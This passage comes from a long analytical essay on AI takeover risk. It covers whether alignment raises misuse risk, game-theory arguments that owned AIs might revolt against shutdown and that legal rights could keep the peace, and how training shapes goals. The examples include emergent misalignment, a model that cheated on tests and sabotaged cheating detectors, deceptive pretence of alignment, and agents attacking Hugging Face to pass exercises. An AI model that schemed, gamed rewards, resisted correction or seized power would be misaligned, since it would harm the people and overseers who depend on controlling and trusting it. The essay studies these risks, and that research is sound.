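Better alignment raises a, which lowers the total chance of a takeover whenever m is larger than h. Suppose m is 40% and h is 10%. Raising a from 50% to 90% increases the chance of a takeover by the operators from 5% to 9%, but reduces the total from 25% to 13%. Alignment would make a takeover more likely only if an obedient agent were more dangerous than a disobedient one. That could be true if the operators were a ruthless junta, or if people trusted aligned agents so much that they gave them far more power. Whether a human ruler would behave worse than a machine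 is a separate question that depends on the values of each.

The formula also leaves out the possibility that a plotter might attempt a coup with an agent that only seems obedient, which weakens the dilemma further. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone who tried this would have to trust the AI to seize power and couldn't easily use people to control it, so a misaligned system could very easily take the power for itself. The two dangers can therefore occur together, and misalignment protects the world from ambitious owners only if those owners know about it and hold back.

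The risk also depends on how the agent responds when its owner gives a criminal order. An agent that refused to help with a coup would reduce both risks, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that alignment need not increase misuse in principle. They conclude that reducing one risk can increase the other, but that this depends on the circumstances and can't be proved by reasoning alone. They argue that many current alignment techniques, and the improvements they can foresee, plausibly do make catastrophic misuse easier.

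This seems right as long as the owner keeps an unlimited right to change the agent. A company can train a model to refuse unlawful orders, then train the refusal away just before using the model in a coup. The refusal is reliable only if someone other than the owner can detect or prevent such a change. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise think good governance would be especially important, along with robustness and with control methods, which are meant to keep even a misaligned AI from doing harm.

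### Why an owned agent might revolt

The owner of an agent can stop it from achieving any of its goals at any time. Salib and Goldstein argue that this could push both sides into a conflict that neither would have chosen. They consider AIs of "moderate power", whose abilities are roughly human but could be well above or below that level. Such an AI has some chance of escaping human control but can't be sure of winning a fight. It can plan and predict what people will do, and some of its goals conflict with theirs.

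An owner has a strong commercial reason to replace an AI whose goals only partly overlap with its own. An AI with a 40% overlap is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap. A human employee with other interests can pursue them at the weekend and pay for them out of wages, but the AI has no free time or money of its own, so whatever it does for goals the owner doesn't share is a loss to the owner.

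In the model, each side can attack the other or ignore it. A human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or bringing it under total control. An AI attack is anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

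If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. The AI does better by attacking either way, and so do the humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have got 3,000 if both had ignored the other. This is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same structure as the choice between two selfish copies.

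The model assumes that a successful attacker gains the other side's resources, that fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over, and that attacking is better than defending. It also assumes that attacks are all-out, because a limited attack would leave an enemy able to retaliate. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't deter it, because it already expects the owner to shut it down if it does nothing, and a court could hardly make its position worse.

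Salib and Goldstein say that their exact numbers are schematic, and they allow that the real situation might be a different game with a better outcome. The weakest part of their game is perhaps that it treats each side as a single player with one decision to make. A company, not humanity, decides whether to retrain an AI, and it does so routinely, often without thinking of the AI as an opponent. The AI in their game also has a reason to revolt only if shutdown or retraining would frustrate what it wants.

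### Why protection from deletion is not enough

An obvious remedy would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed, while owners keep the right to their work. In the model, the humans then choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. With this right, an AI that obeys while being exploited gets a payoff of 1,500 instead of nothing, and the humans get 3,500. A fight would give the AI only 1,000, so it obeys and there is peace, though the AI is still exploited.

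This peace would end if people stopped exploiting the AI and ignored it instead, because the AI would then get 5,000 by attacking them and only 3,000 by not attacking.

The result also depends heavily on the starting numbers. Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, and nothing else changes. To make obeying better for the AI than fighting, the humans would have to give up more than 1,000. That would leave them with less than 2,999, whereas they would get 3,000 by ignoring the AI. They would therefore no longer gain by exploiting it, and no amount of protection would produce a stable peace.

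Salib and Goldstein think AIs would doubt the promise anyway. Each concession to the AI is an equal loss for the humans, so they would always be tempted to take it back. If the humans expected the AI to grow stronger, they would also have a reason to break the promise soon, while they could still win.

### How contracts are meant to change the game

Salib and Goldstein would instead let AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. A court can enforce small bargains between humans and AIs. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked, and later make another bargain of the same sort. A single treaty in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it.

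Without a contract, each such exchange has the same problem as the larger conflict. Once one side has the goods or the money, it does better by giving nothing in return. If both sides expect this, they don't trade, and each gets 1. When a court can punish a breach, cheating yields 2 and honest trade yields 3, so both sides keep their word.

These amounts are tiny next to the 5,000 from a successful attack, but trade can continue, while an attack ends the game. After 1,667 honest exchanges, each side has collected 5,001. If both expect to trade for that long, neither gains by attacking.

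Property rights stop the owner or the state from confiscating what the AI has earned. The right to sue matters because an offer from someone who is free to destroy the AI is closer to a threat than to a bargain. Fines would begin to deter an AI that had savings and contracts to lose. Salib and Goldstein would refuse AIs the right to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, and they make no strong recommendation about political rights such as voting. They would also attach duties to the rights they grant, such as keeping records of how an AI used its computing power and giving regulators copies of its weights.

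The solution has a weakness that its numbers conceal. The figure of 1,667 gives a reward in the distant future the same value as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would in general only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth slightly less than the one before, the total approaches a limit:

value of endless trade = 3 ÷ d

Here d is the share of value lost between one exchange and the next, both from impatience and from the chance that the arrangement breaks down. The total exceeds 5,000 only if d is below 0.06%. If the parties trade daily, peace can survive a combined loss of about 20% a year. If they trade once a year, even a 0.1% loss is too much, however many exchanges follow. Peace is therefore more likely when trade is frequent and both sides expect the arrangement to last.

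Even without discounting, peace isn't guaranteed. If one side expects the other to attack, it still does better by attacking first. Under these rights, peace and war are both stable outcomes, and Salib and Goldstein count on the law to help both sides expect peace. An AI might also trade until it was strong enough to win easily, then attack. Salib and Goldstein accept that the incentives fail for an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and needed nothing from it. An agent that already holds a decisive advantage may be in that position, so these rights could matter most before anyone has one.

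### Barnett's case for freedom

Barnett builds on this work in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, where his main concern is deception. He expects the first misaligned agents to be too weak to take over the world. Their owners could modify or delete them at the first sign of misalignment, so they would have a strong reason to pretend to be aligned. If the law let them own themselves and earn money, they could admit to having other goals and pursue them openly.

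He adds that the policy would have little downside if alignment turned out to be easy, because an aligned AI could give its income to the people whose goals it shared. He doesn't propose abandoning control measures, and he thinks AIs should get a carefully chosen set of rights.

A commenter compares this to giving burglars money so that they no longer need to sneak around at night. Whatever the law forbids, an AI that wants it will look for a secret way to get it. An AI that is allowed to own property might still profit from a pandemic, since AIs don't fall ill. In the commenter's example, an AI could double its wealth if the people mismanaging a joint project died, and it decides to kill them despite a 40% chance of being caught.

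Barnett replies that an AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would usually do better by buying or manufacturing them than by stealing them, because prison or deactivation would interrupt production. The commenter answers that people follow rules largely because they want to fit in, and an AI may not share that desire.

Suppose an AI loses everything if the police catch it. In the pandemic example, the crime gives it a 60% chance of doubling its wealth, for an expected 1.2 times what it has now, so it gains on average. If the chance of getting caught were above 50%, it would lose on average. An AI with no property, which expects its owner to delete it anyway, would commit the crime at any risk short of certainty. So Barnett is right that legal rights can deter some crimes, but they don't deter an AI that is likely to get away with it, as the commenter argues. A superintelligent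 agent might reduce its chance of getting caught almost to zero, and then the risk of losing its property would no longer deter it.

### Assadi's case for property

Salib and Goldstein's proposal requires that people still have labour or resources to sell. In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, an AXRP podcast interview, Assadi defends a version that would work even if human labour became worthless. People would live on income from land and companies, though they could no longer own AIs. AIs would leave this property alone because taking it would make all property less secure, including their own.

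In his example, the other 49 American states could change the constitution and divide up roughly a trillion dollars of Alaskan property. They don't, partly because people in every other state would fear being next. He also points to Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated nearly all the land and factories. Industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, and Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war at the time, so confiscation can't explain all of this, but the collapse is still a fair warning about how much an economy depends on secure property.

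The host, Daniel Filan, objects that property rights are useful because they let productive people make plans and investments. If humans produced nothing, AIs could take their property and go on respecting one another's. Assadi replies that AIs would also become obsolete as newer ones appeared, so an older AI with savings would have good reason to oppose a rule that allowed taking everything from the unproductive. Assadi also asks why, if upgrades could keep every AI useful, people couldn't have upgrades too. Filan answers that AIs may be easier to upgrade, partly because engineers can record their training data and look inside their networks.

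This argument is reasonable for a world with many kinds of AI, each unsure of its future. But the fear of being robbed next gives little protection against one agent that is far ahead of all the others. That agent has no stronger agent to fear, and its copies would have no reason to rob one another if they shared its goals. Assadi doesn't think a system of property rights for a single very capable AI would be viable, but this fear can't be what prevents it.

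Assadi also thinks wages would encourage companies to align their systems. A misaligned AI would demand payment so that it could pursue its own goals, while an aligned one might work for very little. At present, a company can take all the output of either, as long as the misaligned one behaves well. Under his proposal, the misaligned AI would cost more to employ, although one that planned to betray its employer later could also offer to work for low wages.

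### What AI rights could cost

AIs with property rights might come to own nearly everything without breaking any laws. If they started with 1% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grew by 30% a year while human wealth grew by 5%, they would own half of everything after about 22 years and 90% after about 32. By then, humans would be more than four times as rich as at the start, but they might no longer be able to outbid AIs for land, energy or political influence.

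Governments could limit this with taxes, or forbid AIs from spending money on weapons and lobbying, as Salib and Goldstein suggest. But if a tax were high enough to keep AIs from growing richer than people, it would also take away much of what the AIs gain from peaceful trade. An augmented human could accumulate wealth in the same way.

Rights could also give an AI time to become too strong to resist. Salib and Goldstein describe an AI of moderate power that receives rights, uses its income to become more powerful, and ends up able to defeat humanity easily. They accept this danger but think rights would reduce the risk overall, because in their model war is almost certain without them. Their argument depends on that model being right. If owners can keep such systems under control for some years, granting rights would mean giving up a restraint that works in return for an uncertain peace.

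The rights that would reassure an AI would also make it harder for people to correct. A company can now withdraw a faulty model in an afternoon. If the model had a right to exist and to keep its goals, the company would need the model's consent or a court order, which the model could hire lawyers to contest.

Salib and Goldstein consider the worry that granting AIs rights might be irreversible. They answer that if AIs attempted something terrible, people would unite against them and the rights wouldn't stop people from acting. That may be true, but it undermines the rest of their case. Peace depends on AIs relying on their rights, and an AI has less reason to do that if it expects people to cancel them in a crisis. The rights have to be hard enough to withdraw that AIs believe in them, while still leaving people able to act on a warning.

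Separating the parts of ownership might ease this conflict. An AI could keep some of its earnings and be protected from a private owner who wanted to delete it for profit, while a public authority could still stop it if there was evidence that it was dangerous. The law treats people in a similar way, since a court can imprison someone but an employer can't. Salib and Goldstein note that even a stop button that only sometimes worked would give AIs more to lose by revolting. So would a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, because AIs need those chips more than people do. The arrangement would last only as long as the authority was still able to stop the AI.

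## What changes with where the goals come from

If nobody can stop an agent, what it does depends on its goals. A person's goals come from evolution and upbringing. Present-day AI systems get theirs from training, first on human writing and then with rewards, and the makers of a future system might specify its goals directly. Each process favours some goals over others, so knowing where an agent's goals came from gives some idea of what it would do with power.

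### Evolution and upbringing

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) traces human goals to the fact that living things die unless they keep working to stay alive. Animals that fail to find food or avoid danger leave no descendants, so evolution favoured animals with internal signals that rule out bad choices in advance. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. Hunger, fear and love of one's children presumably arose in much the same way.

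Evolution kept whatever signals left the most descendants, whether or not they made anyone kind. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that this rewarded people for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and often for being cruel. A commenter on the LessWrong version replies that the story is more complicated. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. People often propose an even split, though another commenter notes that this varies between cultures. Fear of rejection may explain some of this generosity, but evolution at least produced people who care what others will accept.

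Upbringing changes these goals through praise, punishment and example. Davidson thinks culture has made people nicer over time. But nobody can read a child's thoughts or watch an adult all day, so people can still gain from many subtle kinds of selfishness.

An augmented human or an emulation would start with goals of this kind. Bostrom (2012) writes in *The Superintelligent Will* that an emulation could keep some of the original person's motives even after becoming superintelligent, but that the copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A treatment that greatly changed a living brain might also corrupt the person's motives.

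### Training on text and rewards

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of human writing. After each guess, the training program adjusts the model's weights to make the right word more likely. This favours anything that helps with prediction, including detailed knowledge of what people value. The model also learns how people lie, take revenge and seize power, because people write about those things too.

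Developers then train the model to give answers that people or other models prefer, which favours answers that look helpful and honest to the judge. They also train it on programming problems and other tasks that a computer can grade, which favours whatever the grader accepts. Davidson expected these computer-graded tasks to make up a very large share of future training.

Training rewards behaviour, and different goals can produce the same behaviour. A model whose goal is to help people will give helpful answers, but so will a model that has a different goal and pretends to be helpful until it can act freely. If the second model is clever enough to keep up the pretence, training will reward both equally.

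In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Carlsmith illustrates the problem with an imagined adult whom Nazi children are training to be a good Nazi soldier. The adult understands exactly what the children want, plays along, and ignores the obviously fake chances to defect that they set up as tests. Patel objects that a model is more like a toddler, who starts out knowing less than the trainers and may grow up sharing their values. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen and says much of the hope lies there. Good values have to take hold before the model understands its situation well enough to protect bad ones.

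*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) distinguishes two ways training can go wrong. In reward misspecification, the reward itself differs from what the designers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward may be right, but the system learns a different goal that earned the same reward during training. For example, a program meant to identify tumours may learn to identify the rulers beside them in the training photographs, so it appears accurate in training but misses tumours photographed without a ruler.

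Carlsmith lists five kinds of motive that training might leave in a model and that could lead it to take over.

| Kind of motive | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Something alien | A taste for certain data structures that developed early in training |
| A useful drive that became a goal | Curiosity, survival or power, wanted for its own sake |
| Reward | Human approval, or the score that training records |
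| A distorted human concept | Something close to "harmless" that differs from what people mean by it |
| The makers' written instructions | "Benefit humanity", which the model decides it can do best by going rogue |

Some of these motives are dangerous only when combined with something else, such as a long time horizon. A model that wants a high score on its current task gains little from ruling the world, but one that wants high scores for centuries would have a reason to protect the source of those scores. Patel replies, fairly, that listing ways to fail can make failure seem more likely than it is, though Carlsmith says he mainly wanted to give some sense of what a model's motives might be.

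### Goals that training produced by accident

In 2025, Jan Betley and his colleagues retrained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as that machines should enslave people. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, although the code was the same.

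Anthropic reported a similar effect in November 2025. Its researchers gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting removed most of the wider misbehaviour, even though the model still cheated.

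Both experiments suggest that a model learns how to do the task and also something about what sort of agent it is supposed to be. The researchers set up the conditions, so the percentages don't show how often ordinary training goes wrong, and the models are now old. But nobody arranged the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, and the agents behind it were mainly trying to get passing grades. That goal is close to Carlsmith's third kind of motive, at least for the length of one exercise.

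The bad behaviour in these cases was easy to recognise: the retrained GPT-4o sounded like a film villain, and the agents at Hugging Face behaved like students desperate to pass. This is some evidence that accidental goals will be understandable, though they could still be terrible.

### Goals chosen by design

Designers who could write an agent's goals directly would avoid some of these accidents. If they can make an agent stably pursue a particular goal, we can predict that it will pursue that goal, and will do so more resourcefully as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom calls this "predictability through design competence." However, the agent would pursue whatever goal its designers manage to specify, which may leave out much of what they want.

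Heylighen explains why this is so hard, using the example of buying an ordinary product. The buyer may care about its price, safety, beauty, durability, effect on the environment and many other things. Even with only 24 criteria, somebody would have to decide how to measure elegance and how much safety to trade for sustainability. Most people also rely on values they aren't aware of, so they can't write them down. King Midas, for example, forgot that he would want to eat when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold.

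Nobody builds today's leading models this way. Companies write documents that describe how a model should behave, but they train the model to follow them, and that training can fail in the ways described above.

Designers could also choose a process for arriving at values and leave the values open. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) calls for AIs that consider moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. He thinks this would be much better than locking in present-day values, and he would hand over most high-stakes decisions to such AIs once they were aligned and well tested. Such an agent could correct its makers' moral mistakes, but it could also reach conclusions they would find horrifying, and by then they might be unable to stop it.

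### The orthogonality thesis and its limits

According to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goals could be, so a sufficiently intelligent agent would not necessarily be good. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. These skills can serve any purpose, so an agent might use superhuman intelligence to count the grains of sand on a beach.

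Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that an agent could be an excellent planner and still lack whatever else it takes to understand moral facts or care about them. This is his answer to the objection that an intelligent agent would discover moral truths and act on them. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what will happen to him on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. His preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

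The thesis is about which agents are possible, so it tells us little about which ones are likely to be built. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence a chosen goal would be easy. It also doesn't imply that training picks goals at random. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) treats it as the modest claim that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal. A claim that a dangerous goal is likely needs further evidence about how the system was made.

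Heylighen goes further and argues that the thesis doesn't apply to language models, because they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also thinks intelligence can't work without values, because an agent can't calculate every possible consequence in a real situation and needs some sense of what is relevant before it can think usefully.

This is a good reason to expect capable models to know what matters to people. But a model could know this without wanting it for them, just as a con artist can understand his victims without caring about them. Heylighen also says language models get their goals from users' prompts and have no drive of their own to survive or dominate. That may be true of present models, but they can still do harm without such a drive. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass an exercise.

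### Why human goals might be safer

Bostrom describes human minds as a small cluster in the space of possible minds. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different, but their brains would look nearly identical side by side. Anyone choosing a human ruler knows roughly what humans are like. Most enjoy friendship, games and love, and even the worst want things other people can understand.

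One of the LessWrong commenters argues that once people have food and shelter, most of what they want involves other people. They may want love, or they may want everyone to cower before them, but both require other people to exist. A human tyrant would therefore be much less likely than a machine to kill everybody, and as long as people survived, a later generation could recover.

Another commenter doubts that this need would protect anyone from a ruler with absolute power. Past conquerors kept people alive partly because they needed soldiers and workers. Hitler protected his inner circle while murdering millions of others, and he might have killed nearly everyone if he had faced no practical limits. A future dictator could also replace human companions with AIs that were funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any person. The first commenter expects most people to keep preferring human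 companions.

Nobody has ever had that much power, so history can't settle the dispute. Shared needs are better protection against extinction than against tyranny, because most human rulers would probably want some people around, but the number might be small and those people might live very badly.

### Are other people's values close enough?

The usual case for fearing an AI's goals depends on the fragility of value, Yudkowsky's argument that the future could lose nearly all its worth if the values that shaped it were missing just one important part. For example, an agent that didn't mind boredom might repeat a single perfect experience forever, and one that didn't care about consciousness might build a flourishing civilisation in which nobody felt anything.

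The argument relies on extreme optimisation. Suppose an agent wants people to be happy but measures happiness by counting smiles. In ordinary conditions, happier people smile more, so the agent tells jokes and cures diseases. With enough power, it can choose from a much larger set of possible worlds, and the one with the most smiles might contain tiny model faces and no people. This is a case of "extremal Goodhart", in which a measure that works well in familiar conditions stops working when an agent optimises it to an extreme.

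Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), points out that nothing in this argument is specific to machines. People's values also differ, and they might differ much more if each person had the power to carry them out completely. Some of his friends would be content with endless bliss in a simulated world, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a worthless future. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians, who want as little suffering as possible, agree about giving to charity. But at the extreme, the first group would fill the universe with bliss and the second would prefer it empty. Selfish people disagree even more directly, because each wants good things for themselves.

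Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. A passenger can take any of them for several stops and reach the same place, but then the lines separate and where the passenger ends up depends on the train.

Two people who start with slightly different values could each think carefully and end up further apart. False beliefs about the world lead to failed predictions, but nothing comparable corrects a person's final values. Some reply that people would come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough, which Carlsmith calls a convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended properly.

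If slightly wrong values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, a human ruler is probably dangerous too, and it matters less that the ruler is human. If the differences between human values are small enough to tolerate, an AI whose values differ from ours by about as much might also be tolerable. Anyone who claims that only machines are dangerous would have to show that all humans' values fall within the safe range and that trained systems' values fall outside it.

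Carlsmith thinks a great many people would do far better than a machine that filled the universe with paperclips, and he told Patel that many humans would probably be nicer than certain kinds of AI if they became all-powerful. But he thinks much of the danger in such scenarios comes from the assumption that one agent, human or AI, has total control. People with different values can live together today partly because nobody has that much power.

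Carlsmith reports an objection from Grace to the idea that value is so fragile. Grace argues that human faces could be called fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose no longer looks human, yet programs trained to generate faces almost never leave out the nose. Training makes mistakes, but they may not remove essential parts. This is more encouraging for an agent that stays close to its training examples than for one that searches far beyond them for the most extreme result.

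An agent might not optimise so hard. A person who already has a palace and perfect health may not care much about a second galaxy, so more impartial wishes could determine how the remaining resources are used. Carlsmith asks why, if this helps with humans, people couldn't build AIs whose desires can be satisfied in the same way.

### Hanson's view of AIs as descendants

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), a Quillette essay, Hanson thinks of AIs as our descendants and rejects the comparison to invading aliens. He argues that most of what people pass on to later generations is now culture, and that companies are giving AIs human tendencies such as humour, friendship, and respect for law and markets so that they can work among us. He expects those AIs to help build the next ones and pass on the same tendencies. He compares people who want to stop this to people who would forbid anyone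 to leave Earth because the settlers' descendants might one day outnumber those who stayed.

Carlsmith divides Hanson's position into two claims. The first is that AIs will be more like us than the pessimists expect, because their makers will shape them to fit human jobs and laws will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this claim needs more argument. An agent can learn to do a human job without acquiring human values, and laws that protect people may stop working once AIs have most of the physical power, as a single agent able to take over would.

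The second claim is that later humans will also be very different from us. Hanson believes values have changed enormously over history, mostly not because people reasoned their way to better ones. In an exchange in Lantz's *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Grace suggests that humans have a core of stable values, such as wanting happiness, because they are a particular kind of animal. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how far human values can vary.

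Carlsmith thinks this second claim is more interesting but doesn't find it reassuring. If our descendants' values would horrify us even after careful thought, that is a reason to worry about the descendants as well as the AIs. Hanson asks whether we aren't glad that the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost any creature is glad to have the values it has, so even a population devoted to causing suffering would be grateful that nobody had interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would approve of us if they understood our reasons. He suspects that Aristotle could have learned that slavery was wrong.

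Hanson's point about drift weakens one argument for preferring a human ruler. We know the range of human values only from people with ordinary brains who lived among other people for less than about a century. An augmented human who ruled for a thousand years might drift out of that range, especially if nobody dared to disagree.

### Davidson's case against the human ruler

Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI taking over the world would be less bad than a person using AI to do so, though he describes his essay as a rough research note. He argues that evolution and ordinary life often rewarded selfishness in people, while companies reward AIs for being kind and honest and don't try to reward cruelty. Companies can also monitor AIs far more closely than a parent can watch a child. He finds current models more patient, honest and unselfish than most people.

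He adds that a human ruler is more likely to be vengeful or sadistic, and that an AI able to take over would probably make fewer catastrophic mistakes. A human who followed good AI advice could avoid those mistakes too, so the second point only counts against rulers who ignore that advice.

Davidson's main doubt is about future training. Internet text is running out, and practice on automatically graded tasks may shape most of a model's drives. Such practice rewards steady progress, good use of resources and avoiding anything the task doesn't require. These habits are useful in a programmer, but an agent with few other drives might fill the future with activity that nobody valued. He hopes that some training in kindness would still have an effect. He suggests making programming practice more like work in a company, where the model deals with colleagues and customers and someone occasionally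 checks how it treated them.

Several LessWrong commenters think Davidson is far too optimistic. One says Davidson's view would hold if companies only trained models to predict text and added a little training on human preferences. But this commenter expects much more training on outcomes, which makes good values harder to instil. Others argue that a system can learn goals its trainers never intended, and that current models only play a nice character. They say a different prompt can bring out a nasty one, and that a model might stop being nice if it had real power.

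Nobody can check whether a model is nice in every situation. The situation that matters most is a real chance to take over, and a company can't safely give a model that chance to see what it does. Experiments can make the nice character more or less believable, but they can't fully replace that test. If a model were known to be nice in every situation, a defender could reasonably ask what it would mean to call its niceness only a role.

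### Which agents would seize power

Davidson compares the AIs that would actually seize power with the humans who would. Even if the average AI had better values than the average person, an average agent might never seize power. He is much less certain about future AIs' values than about human values, and greater uncertainty makes very bad cases more likely.

This can reverse the ranking. As a made-up example, suppose goodness follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) and only agents that score below −1 seize power.

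| | AIs | Humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average goodness | 1 | 0 |
| Spread (standard deviation) | 2 | 1 |
| Share below −1 | about 16% | about 16% |
| Average of those below −1 | −2.05 | −1.53 |

For both groups, the cut-off is exactly one standard deviation below the average, which is why the shares are equal. The average of the agents below it is then:

average goodness of those who seize power = group average − 1.525 × spread

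The average AI is one point better than the average human, but among those who seize power, the average AI is about half a point worse.

The result depends heavily on the spread. Davidson thinks people also vary massively, and that would-be dictators are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless. If the human spread were 2 instead of 1, about 31% of humans would fall below the cut-off, and the average for that group would be −2.28. The humans who seized power would then be worse, on average, than the AIs.

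Davidson also gives a more basic reason to distrust the calculation. Whether an agent seizes power may depend less on its final goals than on its respect for law, property and other people's freedom. A kind agent without that respect might take over to help everyone, while a selfish agent with it might not. Training could give an AI fairly good goals but fail to make it cooperative.

The illustration can include this. Suppose that the 16% of each group with the least respect for rules seize power, and that r is the correlation between respect for rules and goodness. Then:

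average goodness of those who seize power = group average − 1.525 × r × spread

If r is 1, the results are the same as in the table. If r is 0, breaking rules is uncorrelated with goodness, so the AIs that take over average 1 and the humans average 0. If the correlation is the same in both groups, the two averages are equal when r is about 0.66, and the AIs are better on average when r is lower. In people, contempt for rules and cruelty may often go together. If that link were weaker in AIs, they would compare more favourably with humans.

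Some commenters think the illustration starts with the wrong average for AIs. If good values are very hard to instil, a capable AI will almost certainly have bad ones whether or not it takes over, so we would learn little new about its values from a takeover. On that view the average should start far below 1, and the human would be the better ruler under most assumptions about spread. The comparison therefore depends mostly on how well training works, which the illustration can only assume.

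### What power does to people

A human ruler's goals might also change after the takeover. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues tested the effect of power in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), using games with real money. Leaders set the payouts for themselves and their followers, choosing either an option that helped the group or one that paid the leader more but left less money overall. The researchers varied how many followers a leader had and how freely the leader could choose.

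In the first study, with 478 participants, more followers and more freedom each made leaders more likely to enrich themselves at the group's expense. The second study, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time and measured personality and hormones. According to the psychology news site PsyPost, leaders who scored low on honesty were more corrupt at first, but a high score did not keep the others from becoming corrupt later.

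Other evidence is less clear. *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (Zhu, He and Sun, 2024) combined 106 results from 48 papers, with 14,871 participants. Making people feel powerful for a short time had no significant overall effect on how much they helped others, though the effect varied with how visible the behaviour was and with the kind of appeal for help. Feeling powerful in a laboratory is a much weaker form of power than being free to take other people's money, which may explain some of the difference from the leadership games.

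A review of more than 400 studies may reconcile these findings. *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026) reports that power strengthens people's emotions and existing traits. If so, the character of the person who gains power matters a great deal, and the ruthless people most likely to seize it are also the ones it would make most dangerous. But no experiment has given anyone power that was permanent or that nobody else could check.

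One reason for hope, according to Davidson, is that many bad people do harm to get ahead, and a world ruler surrounded by abundance would have less need to. This would reduce harm motivated by greed, though not by sadism or revenge.

A machine might not change in the same way. One LessWrong commenter suggests that a model whose weights stay fixed could hold office without power corrupting it, while another doubts that people could trust a model that kept learning. Fixed weights would keep a model from acquiring new goals through further training, but it could still act on goals it already had once it recognised that nobody could stop it.

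## Would an agent that could take over choose to?

An agent that could take over would still need a reason to do so. Power would help it reach its goals, but it may care about the people it would harm, fear what happens if it fails, or expect to get most of what it wants without taking over.

### The argument from instrumental convergence

A few things help with almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to make paperclips will both do better if they survive and have plenty of resources. Bostrom (2012) inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such things, whatever they wanted in the end. As an argument for expecting a takeover, this needs three premises:

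1. Power raises the chance of achieving most final goals in most situations.
2. Most intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
3. They will pursue so much of it that humanity permanently loses control.

Some versions of the argument go almost directly from the first premise to the third. Dung reasons in *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* that disempowering humanity is useful for a large range of misaligned goals, so an AI with such goals will try to do it.

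In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that each premise is much stronger than the one before. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he were sure to get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Agents usually have several goals and won't sacrifice all the others for one. Even people who seek money or promotion rarely want to rule the world, and most would find the job unappealing.

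The bank example shows that the third premise doesn't follow from the first, but not that a machine would hold back, since a misaligned agent might lack Thorstad's scruples. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An agent that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. To want a takeover, an agent would have to care far too little about people losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss.

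Thorstad doubts that training will produce errors this large in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. He told GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and act differently when it has a task to finish. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined it anyway.

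How bad disempowerment would be depends on what the word means. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks what would have to be true for AI systems to gain power and leave people without it. According to Thorstad, Bales distinguishes three senses of "disempowerment" and argues that in many of them it could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. For example, people might lose influence over the economy and still live well.

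### Counting possible goals

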